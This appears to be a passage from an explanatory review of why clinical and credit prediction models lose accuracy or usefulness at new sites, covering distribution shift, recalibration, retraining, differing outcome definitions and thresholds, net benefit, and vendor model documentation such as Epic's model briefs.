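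The percentages also depend on the method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard two-way split, which first changes the mix of patients completely and then changes the risks. In the hospital example, this split attributes 6 points to P(X) and 8 to P(Y given X), instead of 9 and 5. Both answers are valid, but they measure the change in risk over different mixes of patients, so a hospital shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a small difference between the two causes.

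An average can also hide a large loss in one group. Singh and colleagues therefore test whether accuracy has fallen for any sizeable group of patients, then look for the inputs that explain the fall. They tested a model that predicts unplanned readmission after it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients.

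Their method identified the number of emergency department visits as the leading explanation for both kinds of change. This can be a sign that the variable's definition has changed, and the team found that the two hospitals' visit counts had been extracted from the records in different ways. Reweighting would have treated this data error as a difference between patients. Once the team corrected it, the loss from P(X) was no longer statistically significant in any group.

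### Unfamiliar patients or a weak model?

Hospitals can also use reweighting in the opposite direction, to diagnose why a model does worse at a new site. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied 10,693 patients at five Dutch heart centres who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They trained a model on four centres to predict death within 30 days and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each centre. They then reweighted the test centre's patients to resemble the training patients. If the model still did worse, differences in the recorded inputs could not explain why.

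Before reweighting, the model did worse at four of the five centres than on unseen patients from the centres it was trained on. At three of the four, the gap shrank or disappeared after reweighting, so most of the loss came from a different mix of patients. At hospital 5, a larger gap remained. Azizmalayeri and colleagues list overfitting and a change in P(Y given X) as possible reasons for such a gap.

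Azizmalayeri and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar each patient was. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on the original patients, it reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly, so its reconstruction error measures unfamiliarity. The developers can send the autoencoder to a new hospital without sharing patient records. At all five centres, the prediction model's errors were markedly larger for the least familiar patients. Where such patients are few, Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest using the model but withholding its predictions for them.

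Part of that difference may come from the error measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Unusual patients may be sicker, and when deaths are rare, the score is higher in groups where more patients die, even if the predicted risks are exactly right.

### Recording differences and the causal account

The best example of correcting a difference in how hospitals record data comes from childbirth. *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* (Guedalia, Lipschuetz and colleagues, 2021) describes models built at two Israeli hospitals, using about 100,000 births at Hospital A and 60,000 at Hospital B. One model made its prediction when a woman was admitted, and a more detailed one used measurements taken during labour. When B's detailed model was used at A, its AUROC was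 0.77, compared with 0.84 for A's own model, and it did worse than even the simpler admission model.

The team traced the problem to head station, a measure of how far the baby's head has moved down through the pelvis. Staff judge it by hand. Those at Hospital A used the whole scale from −3 to +3, while those at Hospital B mostly recorded values between −2 and +2. The researchers aligned the two hospitals' distributions of head station, taking account of how far the cervix had opened. This raised the AUROC at Hospital A to 0.82, recovering about 70% of the loss.

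Aligning the distributions assumes that the hospitals' patients are alike and only the recording differs. If babies' heads really were higher at one hospital, the alignment would erase a difference that the model should use. No statistical method can determine which is the case from the records alone, but asking the midwives how they judge the station would help.

Staff also differ in when they take measurements. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) compared three sets of inputs, all from the first 48 hours of intensive care, for predicting death in hospital. The first consisted mainly of the latest values, such as the last blood pressure reading. The second added trends and variability, and the third added the timing and frequency of measurements. Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from one institution, then tested them on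 later patients from the same institution and on patients from 204 other hospitals.

| Inputs | AUROC, same institution later | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped both at the original institution and elsewhere. Measurement patterns helped slightly at the original institution but gave no clear benefit elsewhere, probably because frequent blood tests can mean a doctor is worried in one unit but be routine in another. Models that used these patterns were also more sensitive to changes in when staff took measurements, even when the number of measurements stayed the same.

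Lasko and colleagues explain such results by separating a disease from the process of recording it. In a heart attack, narrowed arteries and a blood clot starve the heart muscle of oxygen, and the muscle dies and releases enzymes into the blood. This sequence is much the same at every hospital. But the model is given only what staff recorded, which depends on whether and when they ordered an enzyme test and which instrument the laboratory used. These choices vary by site. Staff usually order a test because they suspect a problem, so patients with a result differ from those without one.

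A prediction from recorded data therefore depends on the site as well as the disease. If a model could use the true causes and effects of the disease instead, the site would make no further difference. Lasko and colleagues propose approximating this by splitting the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each site, would estimate the patient's true condition from the local records. A disease model that every site could share would then make the prediction from that estimate.

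Lasko and colleagues' best evidence for splitting a model's task comes from retinal scans. De Fauw and colleagues built a model for deciding which patients to refer to a specialist. One network marked the layers of tissue in a scan, and another recommended a referral based on the marked layers. The model's error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner but 46% on another. Retraining only the first network for the new scanner reduced the error rate to 3%.

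This was easy for the retina because experts know what its layers are and could label them in the new scans. Nobody can label a patient's true condition as directly from a hospital record, and in 2024 Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal for such records.

They prefer it to the more common approach of removing whatever varies between sites, which they expect to discard too much useful information. An experiment by Cai and colleagues on satellite images from different years and regions supports this concern. The method they examined trains a network to use features whose distribution looks the same in the old and new data. The method reduced the loss from changes in the features but increased the loss from changes in P(Y given the features), and the network did no better on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

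### Recalibration and local retraining

Recalibration adjusts a model's predictions without changing how it combines its inputs. The usual version fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local outcomes:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

Changing *a* shifts all the predictions up or down, as in the adjustment for the outcome rate. A value of *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which helps if the model is overconfident. As long as *b* is positive, the ranking of the predictions stays the same. Recalibration would therefore help a model like the breast screening one in Scotland, whose scores had shifted, but not one that ranks patients badly.

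*When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) trained a model on the MIMIC database to estimate the average blood pressure of intensive care patients from other measurements, then tested it on 1,060 patients from the eICU database. Accuracy was measured by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average for everyone and negative for anything worse. For systolic pressure, the higher of the two standard readings, R-squared fell from 0.248 on MIMIC to −0.024 on eICU. A version restricted to 16 inputs that both databases record did even worse on the eICU patients, at −0.115, so missing inputs were not the main cause.

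Recalibration raised R-squared from −0.170 to 0.024, and reweighting raised it only to −0.141. Azam and Singh conclude that the barriers are fundamental. Their experiment doesn't establish this for recalibration, because they describe fitting the correction to MIMIC records, and a correction learned at the old site can't account for the new site's outcomes. They also don't explain why the uncorrected R-squared is −0.170 in this experiment when the same 16-input model scored −0.115 elsewhere in the paper. The failure of reweighting is more informative, and it agrees with the result from the Boston psychiatric hospitals.

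Local retraining can correct the ranking too, because it re-estimates how each input relates to the outcome. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used 153,821 stays at one US health system to build and test a model that predicts sudden kidney damage within 48 hours. The study then tested the model at five other systems. For moderate to severe damage, the AUROC was 0.81 on later patients at the original system and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the other five. At the smallest of these, with 19,542 stays, refitting the model on local records raised the AUROC for damage of any severity from 0.71 to 0.83. Some of the gain may come from variables specific to that system, since only 1,933 of the 38,920 variables in the original system's data existed at all six.

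Retraining on local data doesn't always beat a borrowed model. Hospital A's caesarean model had an AUROC of 0.86 at Hospital B. Guedalia and colleagues compared it with models trained on small samples of Hospital B's own births, to simulate a smaller hospital. These scored 0.80 with 5,000 births, 0.82 with 15,000 and 0.83 with 25,000. The caesarean model had lost hardly any accuracy in the move, while the kidney model had lost a lot, so a similar amount of local data helped much more with the kidney model.

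Retraining can also help most people while harming some. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts who has public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its AUROC was 0.69. Retraining it for everyone raised this to 0.73 but made predictions worse for some groups. Updating only the demographic inputs, and only for the affected group, gave 0.75. The difference between the two updates could be due to chance.

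A retrained model is fitted to current local practice. When Pike randomly removed half or three-quarters of the measurements from patients' records, the models that used measurement patterns lost their advantage. Retraining on records with similar removals restored it, but the retrained models then did worse on complete records. Recalibration also restored the advantage when half of the measurements remained, but not clearly when only a quarter remained. A hospital that changes how often it takes blood may have to retrain or recalibrate its model again. Lenders face the same problem, since the subprime mortgage model still predicted too few defaults after yearly refitting.

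### Does training on many sites solve the problem?

A developer could try to avoid these repairs by training on many sites from the start. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) explains that a sepsis model trained at one hospital may learn to predict sepsis from the tests that doctors there order when they suspect it, while an association that holds at many hospitals is more likely to hold at the next one.

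The most favourable evidence comes from *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018). A single model trained across many eICU hospitals worked well at others, even compared with a model retrained on the hospital's own data. When Pike trained on eICU patients instead of patients from the single institution behind MIMIC, measurement patterns improved predictions both at that institution and at eICU hospitals left out of training. They still did when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, the the size of the original MIMIC set. Adding more patients from the single institution had brought no clear benefit elsewhere. This suggests that the variety of hospitals matters more than the number of patients, though Pike treats this as a possible explanation because the databases also differ in other ways.

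Other results are less encouraging. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020) describes a mortality model trained on multiple US hospitals that did much worse in the southeast than in the west and midwest. It also reports that in the 2019 PhysioNet Challenge, a public modelling competition, teams that did well on data from two hospital systems tended to do poorly on hidden data from a third. Two sites may be too few to train on, but in the Dutch study each model had trained on four centres in one small country and still made larger errors on unfamiliar patients.

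A model trained on pooled data can learn to recognise the sites, as happened with the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. If the same inputs carry different risks at different hospitals, a pooled model without information about the site can only learn an average. For length of stay in the Boston psychiatric hospitals, the average effect might be close to zero, which would be wrong at both Massachusetts General and the Brigham. Ploddi and colleagues also warn that a model may fail in a new population if its training data were too diverse.

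The studies may disagree largely because they measured different things. Ploddi and colleagues describe work by Reps, who trained models on five US healthcare databases, combined the models from four databases at a time, and tested each combination on the fifth. The combined models ranked the new patients better, but their predicted risks were still poorly calibrated. So training on many sites can improve how well a model ranks patients at a new hospital, and ranking is the hardest part to repair with little local data. The hospital would still need outcome data from its own patients to correct the predicted risks and choose a threshold.

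## When is the problem a mismatch of goals?

A hospital can learn from its own records how many of its patients develop sepsis, but not which definition of sepsis it should use or how many false alarms its nurses should accept. Those choices depend on what the hospital wants. Two institutions' goals can differ in which outcome to predict, how much each kind of error matters, or what to do in response to a score.

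### One sepsis model and three definitions

US hospitals define sepsis differently for different purposes. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3. The federal agency that runs Medicare judges hospitals' sepsis care using SEP-1, which relies on signs of inflammation, such as fever, together with organ damage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks national trends with the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires organ damage and sustained treatment with antibiotics.

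Dutta and colleagues tested how much the choice of definition matters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They had retrained version 2 of Epic's model on about 250,000 of the system's own encounters, using Sepsis-3 as the label. They then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 and compared the same scores with all three definitions.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
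|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning, in hours | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

With the same model and the same patients, the AUROC varied by 0.09, nearly as much as it differed between Michigan and MetroHealth in the four-system test of version 2. Two hospitals that use different definitions could therefore mistake a difference in labels for a failure of the model to transfer between sites.

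The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1 but its highest positive predictive value under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. Oddly, its AUROC was higher for SEP-1 than for the label it was trained on. SEP-1 may be easier to predict because it relies more on vital signs, which the model uses as inputs, but the study didn't test this.

A hospital can't decide which definition of sepsis to use by collecting more data. According to Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 catches more infected patients than the Adult Sepsis Event, but also includes more patients without an infection. A hospital that wants nurses to check anyone who might be infected could reasonably prefer Sepsis-3. A hospital that wants better federal quality results has a reason to use SEP-1. Epic's first model was trained on billing codes, so it predicted an outcome different from all three.

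### Health spending as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that these programmes have limited places, so they need to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing these patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

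Spending is a poor guide to need when some people have less access to care. Suppose two patients have the same chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work to see a doctor, and his care costs $5,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly will rank the first patient far above the second, although the second needs at least as much help.

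Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Black and white patients. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would also have passed a standard check of the label, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

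The same score could suit an insurer that wants to forecast next year's spending. A health system choosing patients for extra care would do better to predict illness, though even that may not be quite the right target, since the sickest patients are not always the ones extra care can help.

### How costs determine the threshold

Two organisations can agree on the outcome and still need different thresholds. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of developing sepsis. A false alarm causes the hospital a loss *F*, and a missed case causes it a loss *M*, both measured relative to making the right decision.

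The expected cost of an alert is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of staying silent is *pM*. An alert is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which means:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A patient with a 10% risk should trigger an alert at a hospital with the 5% threshold but not at one with the 20% threshold, even if both use the same perfectly calibrated model.

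The formula applies only to probabilities, and some scores are not probabilities. At Mass General Brigham, for example, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Before using the formula, a hospital with such a score has to work out from its own records what risk each score represents.

For a lender, a false alarm means refusing someone who would have repaid, and a miss means approving someone who defaults. The invented figures below show how the profit on a good loan changes the cutoff.

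| | Low-margin lender | High-margin lender |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the customer repays | $500 | $2,000 |
| Loss if the customer defaults | $9,500 | $8,000 |
| Default risk above which to refuse | 5% | 20% |
| Expected profit on an applicant with a 10% risk | −$500 | $1,000 |

If the high-margin lender adopted the other lender's model and its 5% cutoff, it would turn away profitable customers even if every predicted risk were correct. The six-bank credit card study also assumed that wrongly flagging a good account loses 0.45 times as much as catching a bad one saves. That implies cutting a customer's credit limit when the predicted risk exceeds 0.45/1.45, or about 31%. A bank that earns more from its good customers should use a higher threshold.

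### Net benefit

AUROC can't show whether a model is worth using at a given threshold, because it takes no account of costs. Net benefit does. It is the basis of decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. For *n* patients and a threshold risk *t*:

net benefit = true alerts / *n* − (false alerts / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last factor, *t*/(1 − *t*), equals *F*/*M*, so the formula converts false alarms into the equivalent number of missed cases. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than both that of flagging nobody, which is zero, and that of flagging everybody.

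The two imaginary hospitals that share a sepsis model but have sepsis rates of 7% and 2% show how this works.

| Per 1,000 patients | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 42 | 12 |
| False alerts | about 112 | about 118 |
| Net benefit if a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm | 36 | 6 |
| Net benefit if a miss costs 4 times as much | 14 | −17 |

A net benefit of 36 is equivalent to catching 36 septic patients with no false alarms. At the hospital where sepsis is rare, the alerts are worth having if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but they do more harm than good if it is 4 times as bad.

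Some models are no use to an organisation at any threshold because of how it weighs false alarms against misses. Dutta and colleagues found that the positive predictive value of Epic's model never exceeded 50%, however high they set the threshold, so at least half of its alerts were always false. A hospital that considered a false alarm as bad as a miss would therefore gain nothing from the model.

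In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) calculated the net benefit of Epic's model for predicting missed appointments. They tested its first version on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in north Texas, where patients missed 23% of appointments. The AUROC was only 0.58. Using the model to choose which patients to contact was better than contacting everyone or no one, but only at some thresholds between 20% and 30%.

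This means the model was useful only if contacting someone who would have come anyway cost roughly 25% to 43% as much as failing to contact someone who then missed the appointment. If contact is cheaper than that, as an automated text message might be, the clinics should contact everyone. The net benefit disappeared when Agovi and colleagues switched to the outcome definition in the model's second version.

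### The same score used for a different action

How bad a false alarm or a missed case is depends on what the organisation does with the score. A threshold that works for choosing which patients to phone may be far too low for choosing which to operate on, and sometimes no threshold will make a score suitable.

The pneumonia model is an example. Its users wanted to know who could safely go home, which Lasko and colleagues describe as a causal question because it asks what would happen if doctors sent a patient home instead of admitting them. Suppose 2% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care, but 10% would die at home. A model that predicts 2% is correct, but a hospital that discharges everyone with a predicted risk below 3% would send these patients home, where 10% would die.

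External validation might not have exposed the problem, because the model would have predicted deaths accurately at another hospital that also sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The mismatch comes from using the score to decide whom to discharge, so it exists even at the hospitals that supplied the data.

A score that predicts missed appointments can help or harm the same patients. UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, was losing about a quarter of a million appointment slots a year. *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021) reports that UCSF considered using Epic's model to decide which slots to double-book. If both patients turn up, they have to share a short slot with a rushed clinician.

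The inputs to Epic's model included ethnicity, religion, body mass index and financial class. UCSF built an alternative that used only the patient's record of missed appointments and features of the appointment, such as the time of day. It performed about as well as Epic's model. But the UCSF team thought that a history of missed appointments could also reflect a patient's disadvantages.

*Overbooked and Overlooked* analyses the same problem at a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. If the clinic schedules patients by predicted no-show risk, Black patients are more likely than others to get a double-booked slot or the one after it, where waits are longer.

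UCSF decided to use its scores only to help patients attend, for example with reminders or a ride to the clinic. Missed appointments fell by an average of 9% in 12 departments. The evidence is weak because the comparison was with the previous year and had no control group (Flagel 2026, *Prediction without intervention*).

In a randomised test at MetroHealth in Cleveland, schedulers phoned patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%, while a comparison group received standard care. Each group had about 2,900 patients. The group that received calls missed 33% of appointments, and the comparison group missed 36%. Among Black patients, the figures were 36% and 42%.

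Medical Xpress (2023) identifies the model as Epic's, and Flagel says it was trained locally. Case Western Reserve University (2023), whose researchers helped lead the trial, suggests that the extra contact worked because many people in Cleveland lack easy access to the technology behind automated reminders.

How a clinic uses the scores also changes who suffers from the model's errors. In Texas, Agovi and colleagues found that Epic's model predicted about 14% fewer missed appointments among Black patients than occurred. If a clinic uses the scores to offer help, some Black patients who need a call won't get one. If it uses them to double-book, the same error keeps some Black patients out of crowded slots.

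The MetroHealth trial shows that calls helped, but not how much the scores contributed. According to Flagel, no study has directly compared reminders for high-risk patients with reminders that ignore risk. Flagel also points out that a risk score identifies who is likely to miss an appointment, not whose behaviour a call would change. Some high-risk patients may need transport or childcare rather than a call.

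### Watson for Oncology outside New York

IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted treatments for cancer patients into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". It drew on medical literature and guidelines, and specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train it. Hospitals in other countries tested it by comparing its advice with their own specialists' choices.

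Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. The specialists' choice of treatment was in one of Watson's first two categories for 81.5% of patients, but in the "recommended" category for only 52.7%. Counting both categories, agreement calculated from the paper's figures was about 89% for breast cancer and 58% for stomach cancer.

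These rates measure how often Watson and a hospital agree. When they disagree, the rates don't show which treatment would have been better for the patient. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) point out in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* that nobody had tested whether Watson's advice helped patients with advanced stomach cancer live longer.

In *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 165 lung cancer patients in Beijing and found 73.3% agreement. Much of the disagreement came from local drugs and habits. Another 28 of the patients had received icotinib or nedaplatin, two drugs approved in China but not in the United States. When Yao and colleagues counted these as equivalent to similar drugs that Watson suggested, agreement rose to 90.3%.

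*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Yao et al., 2018), a study of lung cancer patients, found 65.8% agreement between Watson's recommendations and doctors' treatment choices. Local doctors used different drugs from those Watson recommended, and they gave chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other instead of together. These two practices accounted for 80% of the disagreements, and the study reports that allowing for them raised agreement to 93.2%.

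Choi and colleagues studied 65 patients with stomach cancer at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. The hospital's team chose a treatment from Watson's "recommended" category for 41.5% of them, and one from either of its first two categories for 87.7%. Choi and colleagues listed the reasons for the 38 cases outside the "recommended" category.

| Reason | Patients |
|---|---|
| After surgery, the team preferred S-1, a drug combination common in Korea | 19 |
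| For metastatic cancer with the HER2 marker, the team preferred a different drug combination | 11 |
| The patient wanted to join a clinical trial | 3 |
| The patient refused a drug that national insurance did not cover | 3 |
| Watson did not take account of a complex medical history | 2 |

Insurance may have mattered more than the table indicates, because Choi and colleagues say elsewhere that it did not cover several combinations Watson suggested for HER2 patients. IBM also cited differences in guidelines and drug availability to explain low agreement at the same hospital, which was 49% in some stomach cancer cases. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites research from China in which economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement.

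These are mostly goal mismatches. A hospital can't act on advice to use a drug that its country hasn't approved, and a patient who has to pay for a drug may weigh its benefits differently from one with insurance. But some of the disagreement may reflect differences in how patients respond to treatment. Yao and colleagues say that Chinese doctors separate chemotherapy and radiotherapy because their patients tolerate the combination less well. If so, Watson's advice was less suitable for those patients even by the New York specialists' standards.

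Timing also reduced agreement in Beijing. The patients had begun treatment between 2014 and 2018, but the researchers used a 2019 version of Watson, which favoured newer drugs. Only five patients had received a treatment that it "recommended". The New York hospital's own past treatments might also have agreed poorly with the 2019 version.

Doctors far from New York can still agree with Watson. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports that Watson agreed with a Shanghai team on treatment for 91% of 250 patients with bowel cancer.

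### Would perfect predictions solve the problem?

An organisation can often tell a goal mismatch from distribution shift by imagining that the model predicts its original label perfectly for every local case. If that would solve the problem, the cause is inaccurate prediction, and recalibration or retraining may help. If it wouldn't, the organisation needs a different label or a different use for the score.

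| Model | What a perfect version would predict | What would still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Health spending | Each patient's future costs | Patients with poor access to care would still rank too low |
| Pneumonia deaths | Who would die with hospital care | Doctors still wouldn't know who could safely go home |
| Watson for Oncology | What the New York specialists would advise | Some drugs would still be unavailable or unaffordable |
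| Pneumonia on X-rays | Who has pneumonia | Nothing |
| Subprime mortgages after lenders relaxed their checks | Who would default | Nothing |

The test does not detect a mismatch in costs. A perfect model makes no errors, so it doesn't matter how an organisation weighs them. With such a model, the low-margin and high-margin lenders would make the same decision about every applicant.

Checking calibration can help distinguish a mismatch of goals from inaccurate predictions. If about 10% of local cases with a predicted risk of 10% turn out positive, but staff still receive too many alerts, the threshold probably reflects someone else's view of how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. If the predicted risks are wrong, the organisation should correct them before it reconsiders the threshold.

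The problem with double booking is partly a mismatch of goals. With perfect predictions, a clinic would double-book only the slots that would otherwise be empty, and no two patients would have to share a slot. The crowding therefore results from prediction errors. But even with perfect predictions, the patients who miss their appointments would still go without care, so a clinic that wants to see them needs to use the scores differently.

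### A hard case: length of stay after lung surgery

The test is harder to apply when the label depends partly on what staff do. In *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a model at Shanghai Chest Hospital to predict which patients would stay more than four days after lung surgery. They trained it on 536 patients treated from 2021 to 2024, then tested it on 184 patients treated there in 2025 and 626 at Seoul National University Hospital.

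The AUROC was 0.72 for the later Shanghai patients but 0.62 in Seoul. The predicted risks were also much too extreme in Seoul. A different rate of long stays can't explain the drop, because the rates were similar, at 49.7% in Seoul and 46.5% in the training data.

The patients and their treatment differed a lot. In Seoul, 53% of patients had an entire lobe of the lung removed, compared with 13% of the training patients, and 61% spent time in intensive care, compared with 13%. Overfitting may also have contributed, since the researchers calculated that they needed about 1,500 training patients. They could not determine how much of the loss came from each cause.

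The label may also have meant different things in Seoul and Shanghai. Hospitals differ in when they remove chest drains, what help their patients have at home and how urgently staff need the bed, all of which can affect when a patient is discharged. The Seoul records included enough detail to calculate the time between the end of surgery and discharge, but the Shanghai records gave a number of days with no explanation of how staff had rounded it. If they rounded to the nearest day, a patient who left after 4.2 days would count as a long stay in Seoul but not in Shanghai. The median stay was about four days in both cities, so rounding could change the label for many patients.

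Whether perfect predictions would help in Seoul depends on what the label means. If it means "will stay more than four days at this hospital", perfect predictions would give a manager who allocates beds the information they need. In that case, the model fails because of distribution shift, and retraining it on Seoul's records might help. If the label means "would stay more than four days under Shanghai's discharge practices", even perfect predictions could mislead the manager.

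Zhu and colleagues also suggest using the score to prompt a review of a patient's recovery. Neither wording is adequate for that purpose. One patient may recover quickly but stay a fifth day because nobody can look after them at home, while another may go home on time and then develop a complication. A surgeon who wants to find patients who recover slowly would need a label that measures recovery directly, such as complications within 30 days.

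## Did the documentation warn the organisations that adopted the models?

The researchers who moved a length-of-stay model from Shanghai to Seoul could not tell how Shanghai's staff had rounded the days in their records. One sentence in the documentation stating the rounding rule would have settled the question. Reading the documentation is also the easiest check for an adopter, because testing a model on the adopter's own records takes data and analysts. How much a hospital or bank could have learned from the documentation depends on what the vendor wrote down.

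### What Epic told its customers

Epic writes a "model brief" for each of its models, but only people with a customer login can read it. This restricts independent researchers more than buyers, because hospitals considering the sepsis model already use Epic's software. The brief for the first sepsis model gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, well above the values Patel and colleagues found in outside tests.

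Even that range is hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues treat it as a 95% confidence interval, which would show how precisely Epic had estimated the accuracy. But Lu, Callahan and colleagues looked at 12 of Epic's briefs in March 2021 and found no confidence intervals in any of them (*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, 2022). The range may originally have run from the worst of the three sites to the best, or Epic may have added an interval later. The difference matters to a buyer because a gap of 0.07 among the vendor's own sites would have suggested that results vary by hospital.

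Lu and colleagues at Stanford chose briefs for models that many of Epic's customers used. They collected 15 published guidelines on how to report predictive models and merged their recommendations into 220 distinct items. Four reviewers checked each brief against every item that applied to it, and the median brief reported 39% of its applicable items. The table groups some of the items by the kind of difference between sites that each could reveal.

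| Kind of difference | Item | Share of briefs reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Setting of the training data and of the model's use | 100% |
| Population | Summary statistics on the patients | 50% |
| Population | External validation | 33% |
| Label | Definition of the outcome | 100% |
| Label | Who recorded the outcome and with what instructions | 27% |
| Threshold | Positive predictive value | 67% |
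| Threshold | Sensitivity | 42% |
| Threshold | Specificity | 8% |
| Threshold | Calibration plot | 0% |
| Action | How to use the model in care | 100% |
| Action | How to fit the model into clinical work | 33% |

The scoring behind these percentages was lenient. Reviewers gave a brief credit when they were unsure, and they could credit it with describing tests in a new setting even if it only advised hospitals to contact a support representative. After talking to Lu's team, Epic added confidence intervals and more detail on how it had handled missing data.

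All 12 briefs, including the one for the sepsis model, defined the outcome being predicted. But the Michigan and Houston teams gave conflicting accounts of the sepsis label, so at least one group of customers seems to have misunderstood what the model predicted. The problem with antibiotics was even harder to see in the documentation, because only one of the 12 briefs gave the model's coefficients or anything equivalent. A hospital might learn that antibiotics were an input without learning how much they raised the score.

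In the one pair of models that allows a comparison, the completeness of the brief did not indicate how reliable the model would be. The briefs for the sepsis model and the Deterioration Index each reported 63% of the items in TRIPOD, a widely used reporting guideline, but only the Deterioration Index kept nearly all of its accuracy at outside hospitals.

### What a buyer could calculate from the brief

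A brief can be useful even if it describes very different hospitals, provided it gives the positive predictive value at a stated threshold and the outcome rate behind it. The buyer can then adjust for its own rate, using odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

odds that an alert is true here = odds that an alert is true there × (outcome odds here / outcome odds there)

If a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how its positive predictive value changes with the rate of disease. In the first of two Michigan studies of Epic's first sepsis model, the positive predictive value was 12% and the sepsis rate was 6.6%. The sepsis rate in the second study was 4.9%, for which the calculation gives a positive predictive value of 9%, compared with the actual figure of 8%.

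The check worked because both studies came from one health system. Epic's End-of-Life Care Index shows what can happen when studies come from different health systems. Patel and colleagues report two tests of the index at a threshold of 45, one on 1,283 Stanford patients with metastatic cancer and one on 215,731 people aged 65 or over in the southeastern United States.

| | Stanford cancer patients | Older adults in the southeast |
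|---|---|---|
| Died | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 23% |
| Specificity | 70% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 22% |

Applied to the Stanford figures, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 5% among the older adults, less than a quarter of the true value. The same cutoff flagged 30% of the cancer patients who survived but only 2% of the older adults who did. A buyer with a completely accurate brief from Stanford would still have been too pessimistic about the model.

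### What the standard templates ask for

Several groups have tried to standardise these documents. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short summary with nine sections that developers can attach to any machine learning model. Sendak and colleagues at Duke followed in 2020 with the Model Facts label, a single page for clinicians that resembles a medicine's package label. They illustrated it with Duke's sepsis model. In 2024, Collins and colleagues replaced the original TRIPOD with TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 items for research papers on prediction models in health care.

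| Kind of difference | Model card | Model Facts label | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Training data, evaluation data and relevant groups | Target population, and where and when the training data originated | Setting, dates, eligibility, and differences between development and test data |
| Label | No section of its own | Outcome | Outcome, time horizon and method of assessment |
| Threshold | Decision thresholds, under "metrics" | Positive predictive value at a fixed sensitivity, with prevalence | Any threshold and the reason for it |
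| Action | Intended uses and uses to avoid | Directions for use and warnings | Intended purpose, users and place in the patient's care |

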